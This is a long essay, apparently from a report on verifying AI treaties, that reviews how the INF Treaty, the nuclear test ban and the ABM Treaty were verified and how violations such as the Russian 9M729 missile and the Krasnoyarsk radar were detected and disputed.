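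Permanent monitoring covered one factory in each country. Up to 30 Americans watched the gates of the missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals, around the clock. The Soviets could post the same number of inspectors at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The treaty gave the Americans a reason to watch Votkinsk, but no comparable American factory existed, so verification didn't really require the Magna post. The United States offered it for reciprocity.

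Panda and McKeon cite the INF Treaty as an example of extremely intrusive verification between states. Even so, the American inspectors at Votkinsk had no right to enter the plant, though they could patrol its perimeter. They lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a day ahead to leave, and their hosts often refused. The arrangement is one way to keep inspectors from seeing too much, since they could check every large vehicle that came out without learning how the factory worked.

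### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The Americans wanted an inspection post at Votkinsk because the Soviet Union could in principle have gone on building SS-20s there and shipping them as SS-25s. The plant had assembled the SS-20 and now assembled the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 km put it outside the treaty. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars.

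The treaty allowed each side to make a missile if no more than one of its stages looked like a stage of a banned missile, so inspectors had to check the second stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, that stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25. Inspectors had to detect this 20-centimetre difference while the missile was in a sealed canister inside a railcar.

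Inspectors measured each railcar that left the plant. If it was large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, they could send it through an X-ray system called CargoScan, which showed the missile's dimensions without anything being opened. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have its cap removed. If one canister in ten had contained an SS-20, eight random openings a year would have had a 57% chance of finding at least one within a year (1 − 0.9⁸) and an 81% chance within two, even without the X-rays. In the inspection game, either figure would deter a moderately tempted cheat, provided that the penalty for being caught was serious.

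The same worry arose at bases where the SS-25 had replaced the SS-20. Inspectors there told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, since the SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern from the SS-25's one. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both kinds of missile at Soviet bases to create a benchmark, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later visits, the inspectors held their detectors outside each canister. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, they accepted the missile as an SS-25. If not, the hosts had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and look inside. An SS-20 fitted with a single warhead might have passed the neutron test, but inspectors would have recognized it if they had opened its canister.

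The equipment also caused the most serious quarrel of the inspection years. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to CargoScan, questioning the safety of its X-rays and how the Americans would store the recordings. On 1 March a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. It sat under American guard for eight days before plant officials moved it out. They let the inspectors look into its canister, but two more missiles left unscanned the same day. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. According to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists site, experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedure. CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

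The refusal was visible immediately, the dispute reached the foreign ministers within weeks, and the Soviet government backed down. Although a critic could see the episode as the start of a pattern of obstruction, a plant probably could not have shipped many SS-20s under those conditions.

The inspectors could tell the missiles apart because negotiators had found physical differences that a cheater could not remove without redesigning the weapon, and because both sides had measured real missiles. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have a harder time finding such a difference, since two model files can look much the same from outside even when the models have different capabilities.

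### The missiles that were on nobody's list

In March 1990, during the argument over CargoScan, the East German government disclosed that its army had 24 SS-23s, a type of shorter-range missile that the Soviet Union had promised to eliminate. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviet Union had supplied all of these missiles before signing the treaty and had not told the Americans.

Moscow replied that the missiles belonged to its allies. This defence had some legal merit, because the lists covered missiles "possessed by the Parties", and the only parties were the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans had insisted during the negotiations that a bilateral treaty could not cover other countries' weapons, because they wanted to keep West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles out of it. But the West German missiles were public knowledge, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had publicly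 promised to dismantle them if the superpowers scrapped theirs. The administration of George H. W. Bush concluded that the Soviet government had acted in bad faith by saying nothing about the SS-23s.

American inspectors had been visiting Soviet missile sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia since 1988, but they had no right to inspect an unlisted East German army base. The collapse of communist rule exposed the missiles. This supports the critics' point about detection, since nobody knows how long the missiles would otherwise have stayed secret. But if this was a violation, it was small by Nitze's standard. It involved a few dozen missiles held by allies that were about to leave the Soviet bloc, and their new governments eventually destroyed the missiles.

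### How Russia hid the range of a new missile

All inspections and monitoring under the treaty stopped on 1 June 2001, thirteen years after it took effect, but the prohibitions remained in force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Special Verification Commission, a forum for settling disputes, also remained. It had met 26 times in those thirteen years, according to the U.S. State Department. After inspections ended, the United States relied on satellites, other sensors and spies to learn what Russia was doing.

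Russian leaders were already losing interest in the treaty. By March 2005, Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov had raised the possibility of withdrawal with his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, according to a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. Russia could have left legally on six months' notice. Instead, according to American intelligence, it secretly began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s.

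That account comes from *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement to reporters in late 2018. Coats said Russia exploited an exception in the treaty. It is convenient to test naval cruise missiles on land, so the treaty let a country fire a cruise missile to any distance from a fixed launcher at a test site, provided the launcher was used only for testing and the missile was not meant for use on the ground.

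Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 km. Observers could mistake the long flights for tests of a naval missile and the short flights for tests of a legal short-range one. Together the tests gave Russia a missile that could launch from a truck and fly well over 500 km. Other cruise missiles from the same design bureau, tested at the same site, also helped conceal the violation.

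The missile was illegal despite the short flights, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, not the distance it had flown. To prove a violation, however, the United States had to show that two sets of flights, each of which looked lawful by itself, involved the same missile. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this may be why the Obama administration had not published decisive evidence earlier.

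### Accusation, denial and withdrawal

American officials raised the matter privately with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014, about six years after the tests began. The public report identified neither the missile nor the date of the violation, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* pointed out, so outside experts had to guess which weapon was involved.

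| Period | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Begins secret development | Has had no inspectors in place since 2001 |
| Late 2000s to 2015 | Carries out flight tests | Raises the issue privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014 |
| 2017 | Reportedly deploys the first missiles | Publicly names the missile |
| Late 2018 | Has several battalions in the field | Announces that it will withdraw |

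For years the Russian government denied doing anything wrong. When American officials said in February 2017 that the missile had been deployed, a senior Russian legislator called the report part of an information war, and the Kremlin said that nobody had formally notified it of a problem, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Alleged INF Violation Isn't So Clear-Cut*. Coats said that Russia admitted the missile existed only after the United States had published its designation. Russia then maintained that the missile's range was legal.

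Russian officials said the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728, a permitted missile, because it had a larger guidance system. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann writes in The Insider that length is the best public clue to a missile's range, because it determines how much fuel fits inside. Krepon (2019) notes in *Krasnoyarsk* that Russian officials also called the matter "technical" rather than substantive.

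Russia made accusations of its own, the most serious about the American missile-defence site in Romania, whose launchers resembled those that fire cruise missiles from American warships. The United States replied that the land version could not fire them. While the treaty was still in force, The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* proposed that Russia exhibit the 9M729 to American experts, and that the United States do something similar to answer the charge about its launchers. Russia displayed a missile canister in January 2019, but American officials stayed away, saying that a stationary exhibit could not show how far the missile flew.

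When inspections ended, the two sides lost a way to establish facts jointly, as well as information. In 1989 a dispute over what was in a canister would have ended with both team chiefs signing a report. In 2014 the evidence was American intelligence, and publishing it would have shown Russia how to hide better next time. Coats complained that Russia kept demanding details to work out how the Americans had caught it. Keeping the evidence secret protected American sources but also made it easier for Russia to sustain its denial in public.

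President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

President Putin then promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones arrived there, although by the American account it had already deployed several battalions. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that in December 2021 Russia offered a different version, under which neither side would place such missiles within range of the other's territory. On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry withdrew the promise, and Russia now accepts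 no limit on these missiles. The ministry cited American deployments in Europe and the Asia-Pacific and said the conditions for the moratorium "have disappeared", as quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short, intermediate-range missiles*.

That October, Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cited a senior Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August. A source said one of the missiles had flown 1,200 km, more than twice the minimum range banned by the treaty. If that is right, Russia's claim about the missile's range was false.

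### What the case says about bad faith

Critics of arms control can draw most of their argument from the 9M729. Russia secretly built a missile that the treaty banned, lied about it for years while the United States complied, and still had its missiles when the treaty ended. Coats thought Russia meant to keep the United States constrained while deploying its own missiles.

The case is much weaker evidence that cheating will go unnoticed. The United States found this violation without inspectors, even though Russia had designed its tests to mislead. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts the INF system among the strongest in nuclear arms control and finds that none of these strongest systems had a known major failure. For the 9M729, that is fair only if the system includes national technical means, because inspections ended before the missile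 was developed. The old inspections probably would not have caught it anyway. They covered listed sites and the gates of a plant that assembled ballistic missiles, but the 9M729 was a cruise missile from a different manufacturer. Satellites and other remote sensors had a better chance of detecting its test flights.

The United States discovered the violation early enough to respond. It confronted Russia four years before the first reported deployment of the 9M729, and the missile could not have decided a war by itself, since Russia already had legal sea-based cruise missiles that could reach many of the same targets. But enforcement failed, much as Iklé had predicted. For five years the United States mainly asked Russia to admit the violation. It could threaten to end the treaty, but that was a weak threat against a government that had been considering leaving since at least 2005.

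The outcome Iklé called "tails we're even" did eventually follow. The United States began testing missiles in the formerly banned range within weeks of the treaty's end, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for them to the Philippines. The Russian Foreign Ministry now describes such deployments as a threat, so the violation did have bad consequences for Russia. But they came more than ten years after the first private accusation, a long delay for a deterrent.

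Russia doesn't quite fit the definition of a bad-faith party, either, because the government that broke the treaty was not the one that signed it. Gorbachev's government destroyed its SS-20s. It was not fully honest about the SS-23s, and its officials obstructed the X-rays at Votkinsk, which suggests it was willing to take small advantages where it could. Those advantages were worth little under close inspection. If the United States had refused to sign because a Soviet or Russian government might one day cheat, it would have avoided a later problem with several missile battalions but faced more than 1,800 Soviet missiles.

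It is harder to say how much of that success was due to the inspectors. They worked as the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union fell apart, and Moscow may have had little wish to rebuild its SS-20s anyway. Gray would attribute the success to the politics. The secret programme began after the inspections had stopped, but relations with the West were also getting worse, and we cannot separate the effects of the two from a single case.

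The negotiators could still have made the 9M729 harder to hide by requiring each side to announce every long flight from a fixed launcher and name the missile. Russia would then have had to give false information about specific flights years before the Americans first confronted it, and the Americans could have checked that information against their own sensor records.

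## The test ban treaty: a working monitoring network without a treaty in force

Remote sensors, rather than inspectors, exposed Russia's 9M729 missile. A ban on nuclear tests depends on such sensors even more, because a government can dig a test shaft almost anywhere on its territory and inspectors can't watch it all. Since the 1950s, governments have argued about what should happen when the sensors record an event nobody can identify.

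### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 under a joint moratorium, which nobody inspected, while they negotiated a permanent ban. By 1961 American officials worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the State Department's official history. The Soviet government then broke the moratorium openly, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it had resumed testing. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within a week, but the United States responded in kind with atmospheric tests only on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the announcement. The delay was partly because Kennedy feared the publicity and needed British permission to use Christmas Island in the Pacific.

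Other countries can detect an atmospheric test because the wind carries its debris across borders. An underground test produces mainly a tremor, which seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell from an earthquake. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in 1963 that the American government believed the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons. (A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.) The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded more than three visits a year as spying.

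In August 1960 the Soviet Union answered an American suggestion of 20 inspections a year with an offer of three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in 1961. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept what he took to be an American proposal of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten in informal conversations without an interpreter. The United States lowered its request to seven in February 1963, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three, and in July Khrushchev withdrew that offer too. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. That month, American officials began preparing for larger underground tests.

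Daley points out that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The difference between them still affected the chance of inspecting the site of a secret test. Suppose that the instruments left 50 unexplained tremors a year and that inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would give a 6% chance of visiting the site of any one secret test, and seven would give 14%. Over a series of ten tests, which is closer to what a weapons programme needs, the chance of at least one visit would be 46% with three inspections a year and 78% with seven. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise a test site, which was far from certain.

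### A false suspicion over the 150-kiloton limit

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that arguments over Soviet cheating were still holding up Senate approval during the Reagan administration. In 1984 the administration formally accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation".

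The evidence was the magnitude of the tremors from Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of how much the ground moves. To convert it into a yield, American analysts needed to know how well the rock under the site transmits seismic waves, and most of their experience came from their own tests in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old and cold and lets more of it through, so a bomb there registers a larger magnitude than the same bomb in Nevada. Seismologists later fitted approximate formulas for the two sites, with the yield in kilotons:

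Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

A legal test of 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk therefore produced a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would have calculated a yield of more than 450 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts corrected for the difference, but for years by too little. In 1986 the CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth.

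As a remedy, the treaty required both countries to exchange geological data and the yields of selected past tests. But they had to do so only once the treaty was ratified, and suspicion of cheating delayed ratification.

The two governments broke the deadlock with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. On 17 August Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans placed a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from one end as it spread through the rock, and scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without any assumption about distant rock. Seismometers elsewhere recorded the same explosions, so scientists could match a magnitude to a yield that both sides had measured. Each side also gave the other the yields of five earlier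 tests.

The results supported the seismologists who had argued that the Soviet Union was observing the limit. The two governments then agreed on new rules for measuring large tests on site, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. By then each country had carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German foreign-policy institute SWP.

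The critics who suspected cheating in this case were wrong because they misread the intelligence, and more of the same kind would not have corrected them. Joint measurement worked because the Soviet Union had little to hide and Gorbachev was willing to show this. A refusal would not have settled the question, because a government that was cheating would probably have refused, but so might a compliant one with other secrets at the site.

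### Zero yield and 44 ratifications

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 10 September 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus, had ended without agreement.

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion and sets no minimum yield, because the negotiators feared that a threshold would create loopholes. The main nuclear powers understand it to forbid any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each generation of splitting atoms causes at least as many to split in the next. Subcritical experiments remain legal. In these, scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives, but the reaction dies out. The United States has carried out 34 of them since 1992.

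A limit of zero made violations of the INF Treaty easier to prove, but it is harder to verify for nuclear tests. A forbidden test that releases the energy of a few kilograms of TNT may take place in a similar tunnel, with similar equipment, to a permitted subcritical experiment, and the two can look the same from outside. The legal limit is clear, but no remote sensor can verify compliance all the way down to zero yield.

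The CTBT will take effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on an equal footing with the United States. The US Senate, where approval requires a two-thirds majority, rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Among other objections, senators doubted that anyone could verify a ban in Russia and China.

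The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that 188 states had signed the treaty by October 2026. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, counted 178 ratifications in February, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that Tonga had also ratified. Under the general law of treaties, states that have signed but not ratified a treaty must still avoid undermining its purpose. Only North Korea has announced nuclear tests since 1998.

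### How the network tells a bomb from an earthquake

The CTBTO has built most of the treaty's International Monitoring System, although the treaty has not taken effect. The CTBTO (2026) says that 307 of the 337 planned facilities are certified and operating. The plan calls for 170 seismic stations, 60 infrasound stations that detect sound too low for people to hear, 11 hydroacoustic stations that detect sound under water, and 80 radionuclide stations that sample the air for radioactive material, with 16 laboratories to analyse the samples. Panda and McKeon cite the network as an example of fully remote verification, the opposite extreme from the INF inspections. It works because a nuclear explosion sends waves across borders whether or not the host country cooperates. An AI training run sends out nothing comparable, although it uses a good deal of power.

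An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, which creates mostly compressional waves. These travel through rock as sound travels through air. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and create strong shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Analysts compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also estimate the depth, because a tremor that began 20 km down cannot have been a bomb. But a chemical explosion and a nuclear one of the same size produce much the same seismic waves. The best remote proof that a blast was nuclear is radioactive gas, mainly xenon, that leaks from the ground and drifts to a radionuclide station. A deep or well-sealed test may release too little gas to detect.

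Under the treaty, any member could respond to an unexplained tremor by requesting a challenge inspection, which 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve within four days. Up to 40 inspectors would reach the country within six days of the request and could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, aftershocks, and signs of drilling or collapse. No inspection can take place until the treaty takes effect, because until then the council does not exist and no state has to admit the inspectors. As with the 1974 treaty, governments would gain the best means of resolving their doubts only after ratifying, and some cite those doubts as a reason not to ratify.

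Money is a further weakness. In August 2026 the United States had not yet paid its contribution to the network for the year.

### What the instruments have caught

North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected every test. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton and a magnitude of 4.1, and 22 of the network's seismic stations recorded it, although the network was little more than half built. The largest, in September 2017, had a yield of well over 100 kilotons and a magnitude of 6.1. A station in northern Canada picked up xenon from the first test about two weeks later, but the network found no radioactive gas from the second, in 2009, and took 55 days to find any from the third.

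This is a good record, but North Korea announced all six tests. The CTBTO (2025) itself refers to the "declared" tests of this century, and detecting every declared test does not show how many undeclared ones the network has missed. Earlier, seismologists abroad found no trace of two very small explosions that India announced on 13 May 1998. Either the instruments, which were fewer then, missed them or the explosions were much smaller than India said.

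The network has also recorded natural events that governments mistook for tests. On 16 August 1997 seismometers detected a tremor of about magnitude 3.3 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its test site. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site, and officials in Washington suspected a nuclear test. Seismologists then found that the tremor had started under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the site. A smaller tremor followed about four hours after the first, as an aftershock would. In November the CIA announced that the event had not been nuclear. The suspicion lasted less than three months, largely because several stations in Scandinavia and Russia had recorded the waves and scientists outside government could analyse them.

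The network can detect smaller tests in some places than in others. The negotiators wanted it to detect tests of one kiloton anywhere in the world, and it can now detect tests of about 500 tons, or 3% of the Hiroshima explosion (CTBTO, 2026). It can detect even smaller tests near sites with a history of testing, because analysts can search new recordings for the patterns of known explosions. In 2002 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the network could detect and identify tests of ten tons or less at Novaya Zemlya. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggested that the network might detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites.

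These figures apply to a bomb packed tightly in rock. A cheat could instead set it off in a large underground chamber, where the shock wave weakens before it reaches the walls, a technique called decoupling. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. In hard rock the factor is more like 20 to 40. A one-kiloton test in salt needs a chamber roughly 50 metres across, and the cheat must dig it and dispose of the rubble without being detected by satellite. The cheat also cannot be sure in advance how well the chamber will work, a problem the National Academy described in a 2012 report as a difficult technical challenge.

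### The tremor of 22 June 2020

The United States has said in compliance reports since 2019 that Russia and China were probably testing in secret at very low yields. It accuses Russia of carrying out tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction. DiNanno (2026) repeated this charge at the Conference on Disarmament, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, but gave no date, place or yield. Russia denies the charge, and outside scientists cannot check it without these details.

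The accusation against China was more specific. DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide its activities. Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, 720 km away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The tremor was much smaller than those from the ten known Chinese tests of 1990 to 1996, which had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). Even the weakest of those tests moved the ground about 140 times as much.

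On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged explosion. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which an ambassador cited that statement to dispute the American charge. On 17 February, however, the CTBTO added that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tons, and could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone. This second statement does not support China's claim that the organisation had cleared it, or Yeaw's claim that the data almost certainly show an explosion.

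Other experts have not settled the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found strong compressional waves, which fit an explosion. But it cautioned that an earthquake can look the same when the evidence comes from a single good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the American think tank CSIS, found no sign of a test that day in images of China's Lop Nur test site.

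SWP is more inclined to believe the accusation. It reports an American estimate that the tremor matched a ten-ton explosion in close contact with rock. Multiplying by 20 to 40 for decoupling gives 200 to 400 tons, more than SWP would expect from any permitted experiment. SWP also suggests the second signal could have come from the chamber collapsing.

Both inferences are weak. The multiplication assumes there was a chamber, which the evidence would also need to show. Without one, ten tons could be an ordinary chemical explosion. And a chamber collapses where the bomb went off, but the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 km apart, and both are more than 100 km from the test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Location estimates for such faint signals can be far off, so a collapse remains possible, but the data give little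 support for one.

An on-site inspection might have helped, but perhaps less than supporters of the treaty suggest. No inspection area may be more than 50 km across, so one inspection could not have covered both of the CTBTO's locations, let alone the test site. Inspectors would also have needed to arrive soon after the event, because argon-37, one of the gases that best indicate a nuclear explosion, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. The United States made its accusation public more than five and a half years after the event. Inspectors who arrived now would have to look for a collapsed chamber or drill for debris.

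Additional seismometers near Lop Nur would help more. Yeaw said that China had refused to allow stations as close to its test site as the United States allows to its own in Nevada, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The State Department has also complained that China blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM. This behaviour is suspicious, but a government may obstruct monitoring for reasons other than the violation its rivals suspect, as Iraq did in the 1990s. American secrecy adds to the difficulty, since Yeaw would not say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

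### Testing "on an equal basis"

The accusation mattered politically because President Trump had already cited foreign testing as a reason for the United States to test. On 30 October 2025 he said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. They add that some listeners thought Trump meant missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said the tests would not include nuclear explosions.

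DiNanno reopened the question in a February 2026 speech, when he said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. This suggests that an "equal" American test could produce one too. China's ambassador to the conference called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume testing. In August the UN's disarmament chief warned that even considering new tests was dangerous (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

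On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada. The NNSA surrounded it with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test. As of October 2026, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992.

### What a hidden test would be worth

By Nitze's standard, a violation matters if it brings a military advantage that the other side cannot cancel in time. The 2012 National Academy report considered what a country could learn from tests too small to detect. Explosions of less than 100 tons could help it check that a warhead will not go off by accident, or develop simple low-yield bombs. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could allow it to improve some warhead designs and confirm that compact weapons work. SWP's calculated yield for the alleged Chinese test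 falls in this range, and SWP thinks its most likely purpose was to develop small battlefield warheads, perhaps for a war over Taiwan.

That would be useful to China, which has carried out only 45 known tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* explains that China's last series before 1996 helped it perfect a warhead small enough for a road-mobile intercontinental missile. But the known tests in that series were large enough for foreign seismologists to record easily. A government that wants to hide its tests now has to keep them small, muffle them and accept less certain results, so the network reduces what it can gain from a hidden test even if it is never caught.

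One or two such tests would probably not change the balance between China, which has about 600 warheads, and the United States, which has thousands, including low-yield warheads on its submarines. A long series might be more serious, because it could give Chinese designers confidence in a new family of weapons. James Baker wanted verification to reveal such patterns even when each violation was marginal. The evidence from 2020 concerns a single day. The American government says there were more tests but has published nothing that would let others count them.

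DiNanno quoted Iklé's point that what counts after a violation is its consequences. An American nuclear test, the obvious response to a violation of the test ban, would be a poor one. A directive from President Clinton, cited by SWP, allows six to ten months to prepare a basic test and two to three years for a fully instrumented one. After an American test, other countries would feel free to test openly, at yields they cannot now hide. *Experts* (Losey 2025) reports that specialists expect these countries to use the opportunity to catch up on American nuclear knowledge, and SWP also concludes that China and Russia would gain more than the United States. In Iklé's terms, this restorative measure would leave the violator better off than before.

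Measuring together, as in 1988, would be cheaper. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites without waiting for the treaty. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to Nevada, and both countries declined. But in October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had raised the idea of exchanging visits to nuclear laboratories. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western reports, adds that the American side was willing to discuss visits to test sites as well. A visit could not show what happened in June 2020, but if the two countries set off chemical explosions of known size at Lop Nur and recorded them together, seismologists could better judge the next faint tremor from there.

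## The ABM Treaty and New START: a violation reversed and a treaty that lapsed

An American satellite spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, and American analysts had less trouble identifying it than seismologists have had with the tremor of June 2020, whose cause they still cannot determine. The harder problem was Iklé's question of what to do after detecting a violation. Four decades later, Russia created a different problem for New START by shutting out American inspectors while saying it was still keeping to the treaty's limits.

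### A radar in the wrong place

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each country to defend two areas with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The worry was that a country might expand its small legal system into a national one. The treaty therefore required early-warning radars to be on a country's edge, facing outward. Large radars take years to build, so a country that broke this rule to build a national defence would give the other side years of warning.

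The Krasnoyarsk radar plainly broke that rule. It stood about 750 km from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Construction began around 1979, but the Americans found the radar late because cloud and long winter nights hindered their satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (1985). They still had about four years to respond, since American officials did not expect the radar to start working until 1987.

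The Soviets seem to have broken the treaty to save money. Krepon, drawing on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, writes that Moscow needed an early-warning radar to cover missile routes from the northeast. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure to support construction. Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose a cheaper inland site and a cover story that the radar was for tracking satellites.

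If this is right, the Soviet Union broke the treaty to save on building costs, not to prepare a nationwide missile defence. Twenty senators argued in a letter filed with Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a radar so far inland gave up at least six minutes of warning, which suggested that its real purpose was to direct interceptors. Their inference was reasonable, and satellite photographs could not have disproved it.

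### Six years of denial

In January 1984 the U.S. government announced that the Soviet Union had "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty, but then did very little (U.S. government, 1984). Pentagon officials wanted "offsetting violations", the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted old disputes settled before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language. Kenneth Adelman, the arms control agency's director, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security, which made it harder to justify an expensive response.

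In July 1988, Reagan's advisers were still divided over whether to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend all or part of a treaty. No agency had proposed suspending anything, according to the staff paper that Powell sent to Reagan. Opponents of the declaration warned that making it and then doing nothing would look weak. But under both options in the paper, the United States would impose one real penalty by signing no treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union resolved the violation. After a review of the ABM Treaty that August, the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) made this position public and added that stopping construction would not be enough.

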